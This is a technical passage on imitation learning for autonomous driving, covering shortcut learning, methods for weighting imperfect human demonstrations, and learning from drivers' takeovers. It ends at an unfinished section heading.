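| Each vehicle hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
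| A circle of 6 m radius | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| A circle of 4 m radius | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| A 120-degree cone reaching 4 m | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The researchers controlled only one car, so the other vehicles presumably couldn't make room for it, which may inflate all the collision rates.

With imitation alone, collisions became more common as the view got worse, which fits an imitation gap. Adding penalties reduced most of the failures, and Grislain and colleagues say the gap can explain why imitation needed them. The penalties also helped the network that could perceive everything in the recording. That network could still have had a gap, because its perception differed from a human driver's, but penalties for crashing might improve any imitating network, with or without a gap. The maze experiment was convincing because it included an imitator with the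 same view as its demonstrator, and no version here had the same view as the human driver.

The explanation fits the results for leaving the road less well. With imitation alone, the network with a six-metre view left the road less often than the one that could see everything, possibly because a narrow view removes misleading cues. Holtz and colleagues found that their planner drove better when they hid the areas far to its left and right.

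Nguyen and colleagues offer stronger evidence that differences between the demonstrator's and the learner's information matter, because they changed the demonstrator and kept the learner the same. Their demonstrator was a program in the CARLA simulator that had access to the exact position and speed of every vehicle, including those hidden from the learner's cameras. They revised it to ignore road users the learner couldn't see, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brake near visible hazards without relying on exact speeds, and leave wider margins when turning across traffic.

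Both versions of the program scored 73 out of 100 on a set of two-kilometre routes. The same network, trained on the same amount of data, scored 22.5 after learning from the original program and 34.1 after learning from the revised one. On shorter routes the gain was smaller, from 83.6 to 84.9. The revised program was also more cautious in general, so the gain may not come entirely from matching what the program and the network could perceive. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same principles apply to human demonstrations. A developer can't adjust a human driver's eyes and ears to match a car's sensors, but could ask demonstrators to drive more cautiously in conditions where the sensors work poorly.

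### Learning a shortcut

A network may learn to predict a driver's actions from cues that have little to do with why the driver took them. The constant-speed guess in the van example is a case of the copycat problem, in which a network learns to continue the car's recent motion. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds, and the training set samples ten moments a second. In 29 of those 30 moments, the car has already begun to slow down. A network that always continues the recent motion will be roughly right in those 29 but wrong in the one that matters most in an emergency, when braking has to start.

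The shortcut can arise even when the demonstrator drives correctly, so removing bad drivers from the data wouldn't remove it. Smoother driving might strengthen it by making each moment easier to predict from the one before.

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested whether a planner could do something other than continue a car's recent motion in the obvious way. They took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's recordings, kept the first second of motion, and added new destinations that required turning, changing lanes or going straight. This produced about 9,100 tests. The planner reached its destination in 51% of the original scenes but only 21% of the expanded set. That drop exaggerates the problem, because the planner followed its most probable path and had no information about the new destination. When the researchers chose whichever of its six candidate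 paths ended nearest the destination, it succeeded in 31%.

Even the 31% is ambiguous evidence of copying, because the test doesn't separate the copycat problem from a shortage of examples. A planner that modeled the road perfectly might also lack a suitable path if its training data contained few left turns there.

Adding reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 31% to 50%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% and departures from the road from 9% to 27%. The planner had been getting stuck in 45% of the tests and now almost never did, but many of those harmless failures had become dangerous ones. The planner's training penalised collisions but also rewarded progress and reaching the destination. Grislain and colleagues used only penalties, which may be why their version became safer.

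The copycat problem persists in current systems. In November 2026, KE:SAI described it as one of the two main shortcuts that its training had to counter. The other is steering towards the points that mark the intended route, even when one of them lies off the road. KE:SAI withholds these points until the last stage of training, even longer than it withholds the speed reading. In that stage, it still hides each of the three points 91% of the time, so about three-quarters of the examples contain none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75) and the network has to drive from what it sees.

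Earlier remedies also withheld information. Zhou and colleagues cite a system that hid the car's past positions in half of its training examples, and another that discouraged the network from using traces of its past actions. The drawback is that a car's recent motion is useful when the network uses it properly, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

Removing a shortcut can also expose compounding error that the shortcut had partly hidden. Jaeger found that steering towards route points helps a car recover from its own steering errors. When Nguyen and colleagues made their network less dependent on the points, infractions generally fell, but the car strayed from its route more often because it no longer steered back towards the next point.

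Open-loop tests are poor at detecting shortcuts, because the recorded driver's past motion is always available and leads to the right answer every time. Holtz and colleagues suspect that their planner sometimes relied on memorised landmarks, and they found that it attended to distant, irrelevant parts of the scene. Their final model still ran red lights in 19% of its unsuccessful simulated drives. In one case it waited for pedestrians to cross and then drove through the red light, which suggests it had learned to go when the crossing was clear, regardless of the light.

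### Failures that perfect demonstrations would also produce

Wang names two limits on imitation, the quality of the recorded driving and the range of behaviour it covers. Replacing every demonstrator with a perfect driver would remove the late braking in the first example and the bad swerves a diffusion planner could choose. It wouldn't stop a single-answer planner from averaging two good swerves, or make emergencies more common in the recordings. A perfect driver would also drift less and so provide even fewer examples of recovery.

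Simulation gives some idea of how much can go wrong when the demonstrations come from a program, which isn't a perfect driver but doesn't text or tailgate out of impatience. In Nguyen and colleagues' main tests, the demonstrating program completed 96.6% of the short routes without an infraction, compared with 86.8% for their best network. In a town that the network had never seen, on routes averaging 12 kilometres, an earlier version of the program scored 58.5 out of 100 and the network scored 4.0. Training in that town raised the network's score only to 14.7. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap on familiar routes to compounding errors and the network's inability to recover once it leaves the route.

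No comparable experiment has measured how much of a network's unsafe driving comes from human carelessness. Such an experiment would train the same network twice, once on recordings of careful drivers and once on equally varied recordings of careless ones, and then compare how safely the two versions drive.

A developer can learn a lot about a failure by checking what the demonstrators did in similar situations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and vehicles, recommends looking for the cause in the coverage of the data, the length of history the model uses, the training choices and the difference between training and deployment. For human driving, the demonstrators' skill is another possible cause. If a car hits an obstacle after braking late, and the drivers in similar recordings also braked late, better demonstrations should help. If those drivers braked in time,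 the cause may be a shortcut, an averaged response or a difference between what the car and the drivers could perceive. If the recordings contain nothing similar, the car may have met a rare situation, or its own earlier errors may have taken it somewhere that no demonstrator went.

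## Weighting and filtering demonstrations

If a car brakes late because the recorded drivers did, the developer can keep the recordings and make the network learn more from the good ones. This is cheaper than hiring better drivers and recording again.

### What a weight does

The simplest way is to multiply each recorded moment's part of the behaviour-cloning loss by a weight, w:

L(θ) = −Σ wᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

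Suppose ten drivers follow a van in near-identical conditions, nine of them at 8 metres and one at 28. A network that outputs a single gap and minimises squared error will learn the average, 10 metres. Weighting each short gap by 0.1 and the long one by 0.9 raises the average to 18 metres. With the same weights, a network that can represent both choices would leave the long gap half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

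Filtering is weighting with every weight set to zero or one. Discarding the nine short gaps would teach the network to follow at 28 metres, but it would be learning from only one driver and would copy that driver's other habits too.

Weighting determines how much each driver's behaviour counts when drivers act differently in similar situations. If all ten drivers had followed at 8 metres, no weighting would have produced a longer gap. Giving all unusual driving a low weight would also reduce the already small share of training that goes to emergencies.

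### Scores and rankings from people

Drivers' own confidence is a poor guide to their skill, so the weights have to come from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues proposed having people score part of the data for how likely each moment is to be optimal. If r is a moment's score and α is the average score, Bayes' rule gives the weight that makes the mixed data match optimal behaviour:

w = r / α

With an average score of one third, a moment scored 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7 and a moment scored 0.1 gets 0.3.

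Their first method, 2IWIL, needs a small set of scored demonstrations and a large unscored set. It trains a classifier on both, uses it to predict the missing scores, and then weights the demonstrations by their scores in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the learner is rewarded for behaviour that this network classifies as a demonstration. The learner has to act during training, which for a car means using a simulator. 2IWIL's weak point is its classifier, because any errors in the predicted scores carry over into the learned behaviour.

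IC-GAIL, their second method, skips the filling-in step. If a third of the demonstrations are optimal, it builds a mixture of one-third learner behaviour and two-thirds poor demonstrations, and trains the learner until the mixture matches the whole dataset. The poor demonstrations already match the poor part of the dataset, so the learner has to match the optimal third. When good demonstrations are scarce, the learner's share of the mixture is small, which weakens its training signal. Wu and colleagues therefore set that share to at least 0.7 in their experiments. This departs from the theory but still produced near-optimal behaviour in four tasks.

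Those experiments used simulated robots, not cars. The demonstrations came in equal parts from a fully trained program and two partly trained ones, and 20% of them had scores. Both methods did much better than GAIL without scores, although the gain was smaller for one walking robot. A classifier trained in advance assigned the scores instead of human raters. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm, but human raters may also share a bias. If they all regard a half-second gap as normal, their errors won't cancel out.

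Ranking two drives is easier than scoring each one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, used rankings of only 5% of the demonstrations and let the training process find the weights. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a trial training step with the current weights: θ′ = θ − μ∇L_in(θ, w).
2. Measure how far the result disagrees with the known rankings, and change the weights in the direction that reduces the disagreement: w_new = w − η∇L_out(θ′).
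3. Return to the starting point and take the real step with the new weights: θ_new = θ − μ∇L_in(θ, w_new).

L_in is the weighted imitation loss, L_out is the disagreement with the rankings, and μ and η set the step sizes. The imitation method also learns a reward function, and L_out measures how often that reward puts the ranked demonstrations in the wrong order, so the second step doesn't involve counting crashes.

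On a real robot arm that had to carry a bottle around an obstacle, this method beat its closest competitor (p = 0.02). It also clearly won on a simulated reaching task, but its leads on a simulated four-legged robot (p = 0.14) and a simulated arm (p = 0.10) could be due to chance. When the researchers removed all the optimal demonstrations from the four-legged task, the weighted method still did best, while unweighted imitation improved at first and then got worse as it fitted the poorer demonstrations.

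Under this method, the disagreement provably never grows from one round to the next, as long as steps that improve imitation also improve the rankings. A more practical problem for driving is that the rankings provide almost no information about how to weight emergency responses if the ranked drives contain no emergencies.

### Resemblance to trusted driving

A developer with a few trusted drivers can do without scores and rankings, and instead favour recordings that resemble theirs. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on driving. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the trusted recordings alone. Such a network reconstructs familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly. If e is the reconstruction error for a moment, its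 score is:

score = (e_max − e) / (e_max − e_min)

The most familiar moment in the data therefore scores 1 and the least familiar scores 0. (The formula printed in the paper reverses these scores, but its algorithm assigns them as described here.) The learner trains with GAIL on the trusted recordings and receives a bonus for reaching situations close to high-scoring ones.

The basic version uses only the situation, not the driver's action. A second version uses two consecutive situations, so that the change between them reflects the action.

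Lee and colleagues first used the racing simulator TORCS, with programs as the demonstrators. The untrusted data contained 48,000 moments, half from a well-trained program and half from a poorly trained one. The table shows average scores over three runs, as a share of a perfect score.

| Trusted moments | GAIL, all data, no scores | GAIL, trusted data only | Basic version | Two-situation version |
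|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 600 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1,200 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

With 100 trusted moments, about 4% of one typical expert drive, the basic version did about a tenth as well as GAIL without any scores. Lee and colleagues explain that the autoencoder had seen too little data to reconstruct unfamiliar situations well, which led to wrong scores. Half of the untrusted data was expert driving, so a lot of the driving that received low scores was probably good.

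With enough trusted driving (1,200 moments), the more careful scoring added almost nothing. Both versions did well, but an older method that treats all untrusted data as bad also scored 0.89, even though half of that data was good.

They also tried the method on a real radio-controlled car, with a person steering for the expert demonstrations. On a track that wasn't in the recordings, the two versions reached 79% and 81% of the expert's score, compared with 68% for GAIL. The demonstrations were real human driving, but the car went at a constant speed and only had to get around a circuit.

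### Estimating each driver's skill

Sometimes a company knows who was driving but has no other information about quality. ILEED, which Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, uses those identities to estimate skill and learn a driving policy at the same time. It represents each situation s as a list of numbers f(s) for the skills it requires, and each driver i as a matching list ωᵢ for how good they are at each. The driver's skill in that situation is:

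ρ = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

The dot multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the results, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. ILEED models a driver with skill ρ as acting optimally in a fraction ρ of cases and choosing at random otherwise. For continuous actions such as steering, lower skill means a wider spread around the optimal action. Training fits the policy and the skills jointly to the recordings.

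Suppose there are only two skills, one for routine driving and one for emergencies. Driver A has values of 3 and −1, which give a skill of 0.95 in routine traffic and 0.27 in emergencies. Driver B has values of 1 and 2, which give 0.73 and 0.88. If 99% of the recorded moments are routine, each driver's average skill over all moments is about 0.95 for A and 0.73 for B. A developer using that average would trust A more even in emergencies, where B is far better. ILEED can estimate the two skills separately if it has enough data on both.

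Only one of Beliaev and colleagues' four experiments tested demonstrators whose skill varied with the situation. It used three simple computer games in sequence and three simulated demonstrators, each expert at one game. When the demonstrators acted almost entirely at random in their two weak games, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three were expert at every game, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below the demonstrators' 0.94. In the other experiments, allowing for skill that varies with the situation didn't help. The demonstrators also played every game regularly, whereas drivers rarely meet emergencies.

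In a test with human demonstrations, six people of varying ability steered a simulated robot arm to put a nut on a peg. ILEED succeeded 66% of the time on average across different mixes of operators, compared with 62% for behaviour cloning with a memory. Both succeeded 78% of the time when trained on all six people's data. When behaviour cloning was trained on only the two best operators, with a third as much data, its success rate fell to 66%.

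The main weakness of ILEED for driving is its assumption that errors are random. If nine in ten drivers consistently tailgate, the simplest explanation of the data is that tailgating is optimal and the tenth driver is unskilled.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, partly address this with IRLEED, which separates what drivers are trying to do from how reliably they do it. It models driver i as following a reward r + εᵢ, where r is the true reward and εᵢ is that driver's bias. The probability of an action is:

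πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a))

Qᵢ is the long-run value of the action under the driver's own reward, and βᵢ is the driver's precision. A hurried driver who always follows closely would have high precision and a large bias, while a distracted driver with sensible aims would have low precision. Training estimates the shared reward and searches for the best way to drive under it, instead of copying any driver directly.

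In a simulated lunar-landing game with biased and erratic demonstrators, IRLEED achieved 1.34 times the best demonstrator's score without further practice, while ILEED achieved 0.84 times that score. In the video game Space Invaders, IRLEED averaged 910 points after training on play by both an expert program and humans, compared with 768 after training on the program's play alone. On a simulated hopping robot, however, IRLEED did worse with mixed data than with the expert's data alone, so simply filtering out the other demonstrations would have worked better.

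None of these tests involved driving, and IRLEED is not guaranteed to recover the true reward. The method could identify one hurried driver among careful ones. But its training penalises large individual biases, so a habit that every driver shares, such as tailgating, will tend to end up in the shared reward.

### Consistency and coverage

All of these methods judge individual moments or drivers. Belkhale and colleagues instead consider what makes a whole dataset easy to learn from. They proved a limit on how far the situations a learner reaches can differ from those its demonstrator reached:

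difference ≤ (1/H) · Σ (H − t) · Dₜ

H is the number of steps in the task, and Dₜ is the mismatch between the learner's and the demonstrator's actions at step t, measured in the situations that the learner reaches. In a task of 100 steps, a mismatch at the start counts ten times as much as an equal one at step 90, because the learner has more time to go off course after an early mistake.

Consistent actions are easier to learn, so collecting them helps reduce the mismatch between the situations in the demonstrations and those the learner reaches when it drives. Covering more of those situations also helps, but the variety is more useful when it comes from driving conditions than from erratic steering. A driver who drifts around the lane provides examples of recovery, but the data also includes the erratic steering. Gusty wind pushes a steady driver into similar positions, and the driver shows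 how to correct each one.

Belkhale and colleagues used scripted demonstrators in two simulated tasks to compare variety caused by random outside disturbances with variety caused by random errors in the demonstrator's own actions. The disturbances generally helped until the data became too thinly spread. The errors were worse for the same amount of variety, particularly when there were few demonstrations. The experiments didn't include driving, but if the result carries over to cars, steady drivers on windy or uneven roads would provide better recovery examples than careless drivers on smooth ones.

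Consistency is harder to measure in human data. For the nut-and-peg task, Belkhale and colleagues compared several groups of operators:

| | Proficient | Better | Okay | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the trained robot | 58% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| Variation in actions | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.061 |
| Average steps per demonstration | 150 | 190 | 250 | 350 |

(The proficient group supplied 200 demonstrations and the other groups supplied 100 each.) By this measure, the worst operators were the most consistent. The researchers suspect that it missed differences in strategy, such as where people gripped the nut, because it compared single moments. Demonstration length was a better guide here, but it would be a bad one for driving because preferring shorter demonstrations would favour people who speed.

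Robotics researchers have since developed other measures. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) keeps demonstrations that score above a threshold for mutual information, which is high when actions vary overall but are predictable from the situation. *CUPID* (2025) reports that intuitive measures of quality sometimes give worse results than choosing demonstrations at random. It runs the trained robot, records how well it does, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the result. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) also uses the robot's own successes and failures, training a classifier on them to filter the human demonstrations.

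These two approaches measure how a demonstration affects the robot's performance, which is closer to what a developer cares about than resemblance or smoothness. But to use them for emergency driving, a developer would need enough realistic simulated emergencies to distinguish the effect of a few rare recordings from chance.

### Which driving data developers keep

Recent work on selecting driving data is mostly about which situations to include, and much less about who drove well. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divide recordings into groups and estimate how much more data from each would improve the planner's score. They then repeatedly add data from the group with the largest estimated gain. This beat other selection methods with up to 80% less data. They used the score from NAVSIM's second version, which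 waives rules that the recorded driver also broke, so it gives the method little basis for avoiding such recordings.

*Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the driving model's internal representation of its surroundings to look for challenging scenes. Trained on 30% of the training data in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, the model performed nearly as well as it did when trained on the full set. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) cites a result in which a planner trained on 10% of scenes, selected by a difficulty predictor, did as well as one trained on all of them and had far fewer collisions. The paper's own method treats other cars on the road as extra demonstrators. It removes parked cars and favours vehicles that turn or change lanes, though these manoeuvres aren't necessarily examples of good driving.

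These results suggest that much routine driving data is redundant and that discarding it can make a planner safer. They don't show that removing careless drivers' data helps, because none of these methods is designed to identify those drivers.

A developer can also plan which situations to cover before recording. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a project that began with about seven minutes of manual driving in a simulator. The trained car could follow the road, but it collided in about one run in ten, and its failures were concentrated where there was little data. The project later used the simulator's autopilot as the demonstrator, but the autopilot chose its direction at random at junctions, which left turns under-represented. The final version therefore listed the possible manoeuvres from every starting point and collected examples of each. Developers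 could not safely collect examples of emergencies this way with human drivers on public roads.

### How a correct swerve gets thrown away

Suppose the trusted recordings contain only routine driving, and the autoencoder has an error of 1 on a typical moment, 2 on a car following too closely, 9.5 on a panicked swerve and 10 on a correct one. These numbers are invented, but with Lee and colleagues' formula they give the following scores:

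| Moment | Reconstruction error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Routine driving | 1 | 1.00 |
| Following too closely | 2 | 0.89 |
| Panicked swerve | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| Correct swerve | 10 | 0.00 |

A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would keep the tailgating and discard both swerves. The formula always gives zero to the least familiar moment in the data, however well the driver responded. Lee and colleagues' result with 100 trusted moments suggests that this is a real risk, although their unfamiliar moments came from ordinary racing, not emergencies.

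Other measures could have the same problem. *SCIZOR* (2025), a robotics method, removes individual moments in which the robot makes little progress towards its goal, which in a car could include an emergency stop. It also removes near-duplicates, which would thin out routine driving and so give rare events a larger share of the data.

Having people score a random sample of demonstrations doesn't solve the problem, because the sample would contain too few rare events. The 1,800-hour dataset discussed earlier has an estimated 32 minutes of them. A random fifth would include about six and a half minutes, from which a classifier would have to predict the scores for the rest. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) trained a predictor on scores from one setting, such as a simulated robot, and applied it to unscored demonstrations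 in another. Raters could perhaps score staged emergencies in a driving simulator to train a similar predictor for real driving, but the method has only been tested on robots.

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, propose judging an action by the situation it leads to. They train a classifier to recognise situations that trusted demonstrators reach. When an untrusted recording reaches such a situation, their method keeps the actions just before it, even if they look nothing like trusted behaviour. In situations the trusted demonstrators covered, the method imitates only them. A correct swerve that ends with the car back in its lane would therefore stay in the training data, and the car would still learn routine driving from careful drivers.

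This method did best on 20 of 21 simulated robotics and navigation tasks, often by a wide margin. In one maze task it scored 65 out of 100, while the best alternative scored 6. Yue and colleagues say it would naturally suit self-driving companies, which have a little data from experienced drivers and a lot from ordinary ones, but none of their tests involved driving.

The method would probably keep most late responses, because recorded emergencies usually end well even when the driver responds late. It might also discard a demonstration in which the driver took the best available option and stopped on the verge, if no trusted driver had ever stopped there.

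Another reply is to separate rare situations first and compare drivers only within them. This would compare a swerve with other responses to a sudden obstacle rather than with an uneventful drive to work. Xu and colleagues at Waymo took the first step by searching a very large set of logs for rare situations, using hand-written rules and a language model that can interpret images. They sorted the results into 11 categories, such as cut-ins, debris on the road and construction zones. The sorting doesn't establish which drivers in a category responded well.

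*RoG-DAgger* (2026) selects data by disagreement instead of resemblance. In the CARLA simulator, it keeps moments when the driving model and an expert program disagree, for example by more than 0.5 metres per second in their target speed, and drops uninformative moments with little movement. This preserves unusual responses, but it works only because the researchers trust the expert program. With human drivers, a large disagreement could mean that either the model or the driver is wrong.

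None of these studies measures how many good emergency responses a filter keeps and how many bad ones it removes. Estimating each driver's emergency skill would require several emergencies per driver, and even data pooled across drivers can be sparse. Sarkar and colleagues' dataset, for example, has only 31 cases of steering for learning how good swerves differ from bad ones.

Rare, safety-critical driving makes up a small enough share of the data for people to review it carefully. If the share is 0.03%, NVIDIA's 80,000 hours would contain about 24 hours of it. A developer could apply automatic filters only to routine driving and have several people watch every rare event before deciding what to keep.

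## Learning from drivers' takeovers

Weighting and filtering recorded driving can't add situations that the drivers never got into. A car trained on those recordings will sometimes make errors that put it in such situations. If a person supervising the car then takes control, the recording shows what a human did in a situation that the model had reached.

Suppose a self-driving car is following a van at 50 km/h and doesn't slow down when the van does, so the supervising driver brakes. Logs of ordinary driving contain few examples of braking with so short a gap and so high a closing speed, because a human driver would usually have braked earlier. The takeover also marks a point where the model may have failed, so developers don't have to search thousands of hours of driving to find it.

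### DAgger and its human-controlled version

DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced for collecting such corrections, is short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. An expert drives, and the developer trains a first model on the recording by behaviour cloning.
2. The model drives, and the developer records the situations it reaches. In some versions the expert's choices control the car part of the time, at random, and less often in later rounds.
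3. The expert gives the action they would take in each of those situations, even when the model is in control.
4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new model on the whole set and goes back to step 2. After the last round, the developer keeps the model that did best in validation.

The training set gradually comes to include more of the situations the model reaches when it drives. If the expert can recover quickly from any single mistake, the upper limit on the model's extra errors then grows in proportion to the length of the drive instead of the square of that length.

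Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator and a track that the kart could fall off. More laps of ordinary demonstrations didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

The third step is awkward for a person in a real car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people rely on feeling how a vehicle responds. With DAgger, drivers either turn a wheel that has no effect or share control with a model that keeps taking over, which can feel like a delay in the steering. They may then overcorrect, and the model learns from the overcorrections. In the paper's simulations, DAgger became less stable in later rounds, when the human had less control. Kelly and colleagues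 suspect that the apparent delay was the cause but didn't test this separately.

An alternative, "human-gated" DAgger, lets a human expert decide when to switch control. The expert watches the model drive, takes full control when the situation looks unsafe, and hands it back once the car is safe. Only the expert's driving goes into the training set.

Kelly and colleagues tested this method, HG-DAgger, on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles. The model trained by behaviour cloning collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger model collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger model did neither. They acknowledge that the test included too little driving to establish a difference. They also warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which a human can't quickly recognise and react to danger, which rules out many emergencies.

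### What the timing of a takeover reveals

The moment of a takeover is informative even without the driving that follows. Kelly and colleagues used it to set a limit on model uncertainty. Their model was an ensemble of networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the expert took over. They set the limit at the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the trained model collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from situations above this limit as when it started from similar situations below it.

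Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also used the periods when nobody took over. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assigns each action a in a situation s a cost, Q(s, a), and the car chooses the action with the lowest cost. Training adjusts the costs to satisfy three conditions:

- While the driver leaves the car alone, its actions are "good enough", so their cost should be at most a fixed limit, B.
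- Just before a takeover, its actions are bad, so their cost should be above B.
- During the takeover, the driver's action should cost less than any other action available.

An action can be "good enough" even if the driver would have chosen a different one. For example, the car can keep a different following distance than the driver would, as long as the driver tolerates it.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method with a human supervisor and a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn. Behaviour cloning still produced collisions after 1,680 steps of human driving. HG-DAgger avoided them with only 223 such steps and the new method with 311. However, the HG-DAgger model, trained largely on abrupt recoveries, steered almost twice as jerkily as the human. The new method's model, which had also learned from the stretches where the supervisor didn't intervene, was only about 18%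 jerkier than the human.

They also used a simulation with a program as the supervisor and varied how readily it intervened. An intermediate threshold worked best, because a supervisor that intervened very early prevented the model from making mistakes it could learn from, and one that almost never intervened provided too few corrections. The program applied the same threshold every time, whereas a person's threshold may change with tiredness, mood or trust in the car.

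### The supervising driver as demonstrator

Expert Intervention Learning counts a takeover as criticism and the lack of one as approval. This is reasonable if the driver is watching the road, judges the car's driving correctly and acts in time. But drivers sometimes take over late, take over needlessly or fail to take over when they should.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest set of real takeovers covered here, with 16,446 by 364 drivers supervising driver-assistance systems in 99 car models. Wang and Zhou kept only the 6,206 in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle. In most of the rest, the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at something like a red light, which the system couldn't handle. A developer who treated all 16,446 as signs that the car steered or braked badly would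 mislabel many of them.

In 2,031 of the remaining takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the five seconds before.

Even a timely takeover can produce this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily mean that drivers take over late. If a car is 20 metres behind a van and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is four seconds. It keeps falling until the car is slowing by 1.25 metres per second squared more than the van is (the square of the closing speed divided by the gap). Any driver needs a moment to brake that hard. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

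Wang and Zhou's manual review of 749 safety-critical takeovers provides better evidence of late takeovers. In 323 of these cases, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and after the takeover, the time to collision fell below two seconds in 40% of those. Wang and Zhou selected the cases partly for their low safety margins, so the sample doesn't show how common late takeovers are. Some of the drivers may also have had a sensible reason to wait, since a person supervising the system, unlike one driving normally, may expect the car to brake by itself at any moment.

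Takeovers still contain information about what the car should have done earlier. Wang and Zhou fitted a simple model to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to simulate how a human would have driven in the second before the takeover. The faster the real car was closing in compared with the simulated driver, the more likely a takeover became. The comparison only slightly improved predictions of when drivers would take over, so it leaves most of their decisions unexplained.

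Some drivers take over when the car is already handling a hazard. *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) cites a simulator study in which the car braked hard for a vehicle that had cut in. Drivers intervened between 15.7% and 25.5% of the time, and their interventions could lead to collisions. In another simulator study, drivers who had to take over during an emergency lane change tended to leave the lane or hit the obstacle. A model that imitated such takeovers could learn to abandon a correct manoeuvre halfway through.

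Britten and colleagues tested 36 people in a real car, with an experimenter in the back seat secretly playing the part of the automated system. After about two hours on public roads, each person rode along a test track behind another vehicle. Both vehicles then braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box in the lane. Only two people intervened, both safely, by pressing the brake.

Leaving the car alone was a good response for the others, because it was going to miss the box without their help. The manoeuvre was moderate by design, at about 0.3 g, and the researchers had told participants that they didn't need to watch the road in this mode.

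Some of this inaction also shouldn't be counted as approval. Just before the manoeuvre began, 12 of the 34 people with usable video were looking away from the road ahead. None of the 12 intervened, so Expert Intervention Learning would have labelled the car's driving as good enough, although these people hadn't been watching it.

Missing takeovers are more serious in systems that require supervision. Britten and colleagues cite experiments in which some drivers supervising such systems hit an object despite having their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. A developer who treated the lack of a takeover as approval would label much of the approach to that object as good driving.

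### Moving the correction earlier

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tried to learn from human takeovers while allowing for these faults. Their data come from production cars that run an end-to-end model under human supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. When a driver takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 takeover segments. In the raw logs, the most common problems were navigation (35.8%), lane changes (33.5%) and obstacle avoidance (22.3%).

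The model plans six seconds ahead, so its training target at each moment is the path the car took over the next six seconds. Two seconds before a takeover, that path consists of two seconds of the model's driving and then four seconds of the human's correction. If the model was making a mistake, direct imitation trains it to continue the mistake for two seconds and then correct it.

Ren and colleagues replace some of these targets in four steps:

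1. **Shift the correction earlier.** They cut the first 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds from the recorded path and move the remainder so that it starts at the car's current position. They reject a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its direction by more than 30 degrees.
2. **Add variants of the model's own plans.** The model proposes 32 paths at each moment, and the researchers make three randomly stretched or shrunken copies of each. These provide alternatives when the takeover was needless or the shifted correction doesn't fit the road.
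3. **Train a scorer.** A separate network learns to rate all these paths, without any ratings from human judges. In most driving, it learns to prefer the path closest to what the car or driver did. In the six seconds before a takeover, that lesson counts only a tenth as much, and the network also learns to lower the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives.
4. **Replace the target selectively.** They replace the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best alternative scores more than 0.1 higher. They then retrain the planning part of the model.

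Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h continued for two seconds before the driver took over and braked to a stop. Cutting 1.5 seconds from the start of that path leaves the braking unchanged but brings the stopping point 21 metres closer. A driver who braked well but late can therefore still provide a useful demonstration, but the cut does not correct braking that was too gentle.

The method doesn't identify which takeovers were needless. Training counts every takeover against the path that led up to it, even if that path was safe. Good driving is still protected, because the scorer also trains on thousands of other scenes and a replacement path must score clearly higher than the original.

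### What the shifted corrections achieved

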